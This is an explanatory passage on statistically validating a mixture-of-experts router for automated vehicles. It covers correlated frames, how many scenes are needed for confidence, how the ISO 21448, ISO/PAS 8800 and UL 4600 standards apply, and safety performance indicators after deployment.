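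The engineers have to define a mistake before the test, for example as a choice that causes an avoidable crash. Otherwise a near-tie between two good experts would count against the router. The result applies only to the scenario type tested. A clean record with hidden pedestrians supports no claim about landslides, and if all 299 pedestrians were adults in daylight, it is weak evidence about children at night. Covering all 44 scenario types in Bench2Drive would take 13,156 scenes, or 29,700 for 95% confidence in all 44 claims together.

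Frames from the same drive don't count as independent scenes. At ten frames a second, 299 frames cover only 30 seconds, with the same street, light and pedestrian throughout. If the router recognises the pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. With a correlation of $\rho$ between any two frames, $n$ frames are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent scenes. For 299 frames and $\rho=0.9$, that is 1.1. Repeated restarts from one saved state have the same problem. They help to measure how much the outcome varies, but they don't add new scenes.

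This also limits the evidence from large test sets. *DeltaForge* first split each dataset by scene, so that no scene appears in both training and test, and then cut the scenes into clips. The European truck data contain 3,172 test clips, but clips from one scene resemble each other, so there are fewer independent scenes. The unfamiliar indoor garage has 297 clips, two fewer than required even if each came from a different drive.

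### What safety standards ask for

Three published documents cover the safety of automated vehicles more broadly. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken. Its examples include algorithms that cope badly with variations in sensor input or the environment, especially those that use machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim. UL 4600, an American standard, calls for a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

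Developers have to work out for themselves what these documents mean for a router. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't focus on the details of specific AI methods. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, from one of the standard's main contributors, says that UL 4600 doesn't require a particular technology or design either. Under ISO 21448, misrouting would probably count as a "performance insufficiency", and the fog that leads to it as a "triggering condition".

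ISO 21448 has a separate clause on unknown scenarios, which calls for validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the remaining risk. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones. Scenario types withheld from training can provide part of this evidence because they are new to the model. But the engineers chose them, so the test shows how the router responds to new scenarios, not how often such scenarios occur on the road.

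The standards also raise the question of how low the misrouting rate has to be. A draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), mentions one accident per given number of kilometres as an example of a reasonable level of risk. To apply such a limit to a router, developers have to convert it into a misrouting rate. Suppose they accept one crash from misrouting per 10 million kilometres, and the car encounters a hidden pedestrian every 10,000 kilometres, or 1,000 times over that distance. If one misrouting in five causes a crash, the router may choose wrongly in five of those encounters, or 0.5%. To show this, the engineers would need a clean record in 598 scenes rather than 299.

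The numbers in this example would be hard to measure in practice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already converted the risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that they have not done so for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. A router is only one part of the AI component, so setting a limit for the router requires a further conversion.

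The evidence from restarted scenes depends on the simulator, and withholding scenario types depends on knowing what is in the training data. The part of UL 4600's scope that GlobalSpec reproduces includes the effects of both inaccurate simulation models and incomplete or biased training data. A safety case that relies on restarted scenes would therefore have to show that simulated fog affects the router much as real fog does. Engineers could help show this by comparing the router's choices on recordings of real drives in fog with its choices in simulated copies of the same scenes.

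Testing also has to continue after the cars are on the road. Edge Case Research (2020), in its slides on UL 4600, describes safety performance indicators, which track whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether data from the road look as expected. For a router, one indicator could be how often each expert runs. Suppose the braking expert produced 0.5% of all plans in testing but produces only 0.1% in a new city. Emergencies may be rarer there, or the router may be missing them. Engineers can tell which by running every expert on a sample of the new recordings and measuring the regret.
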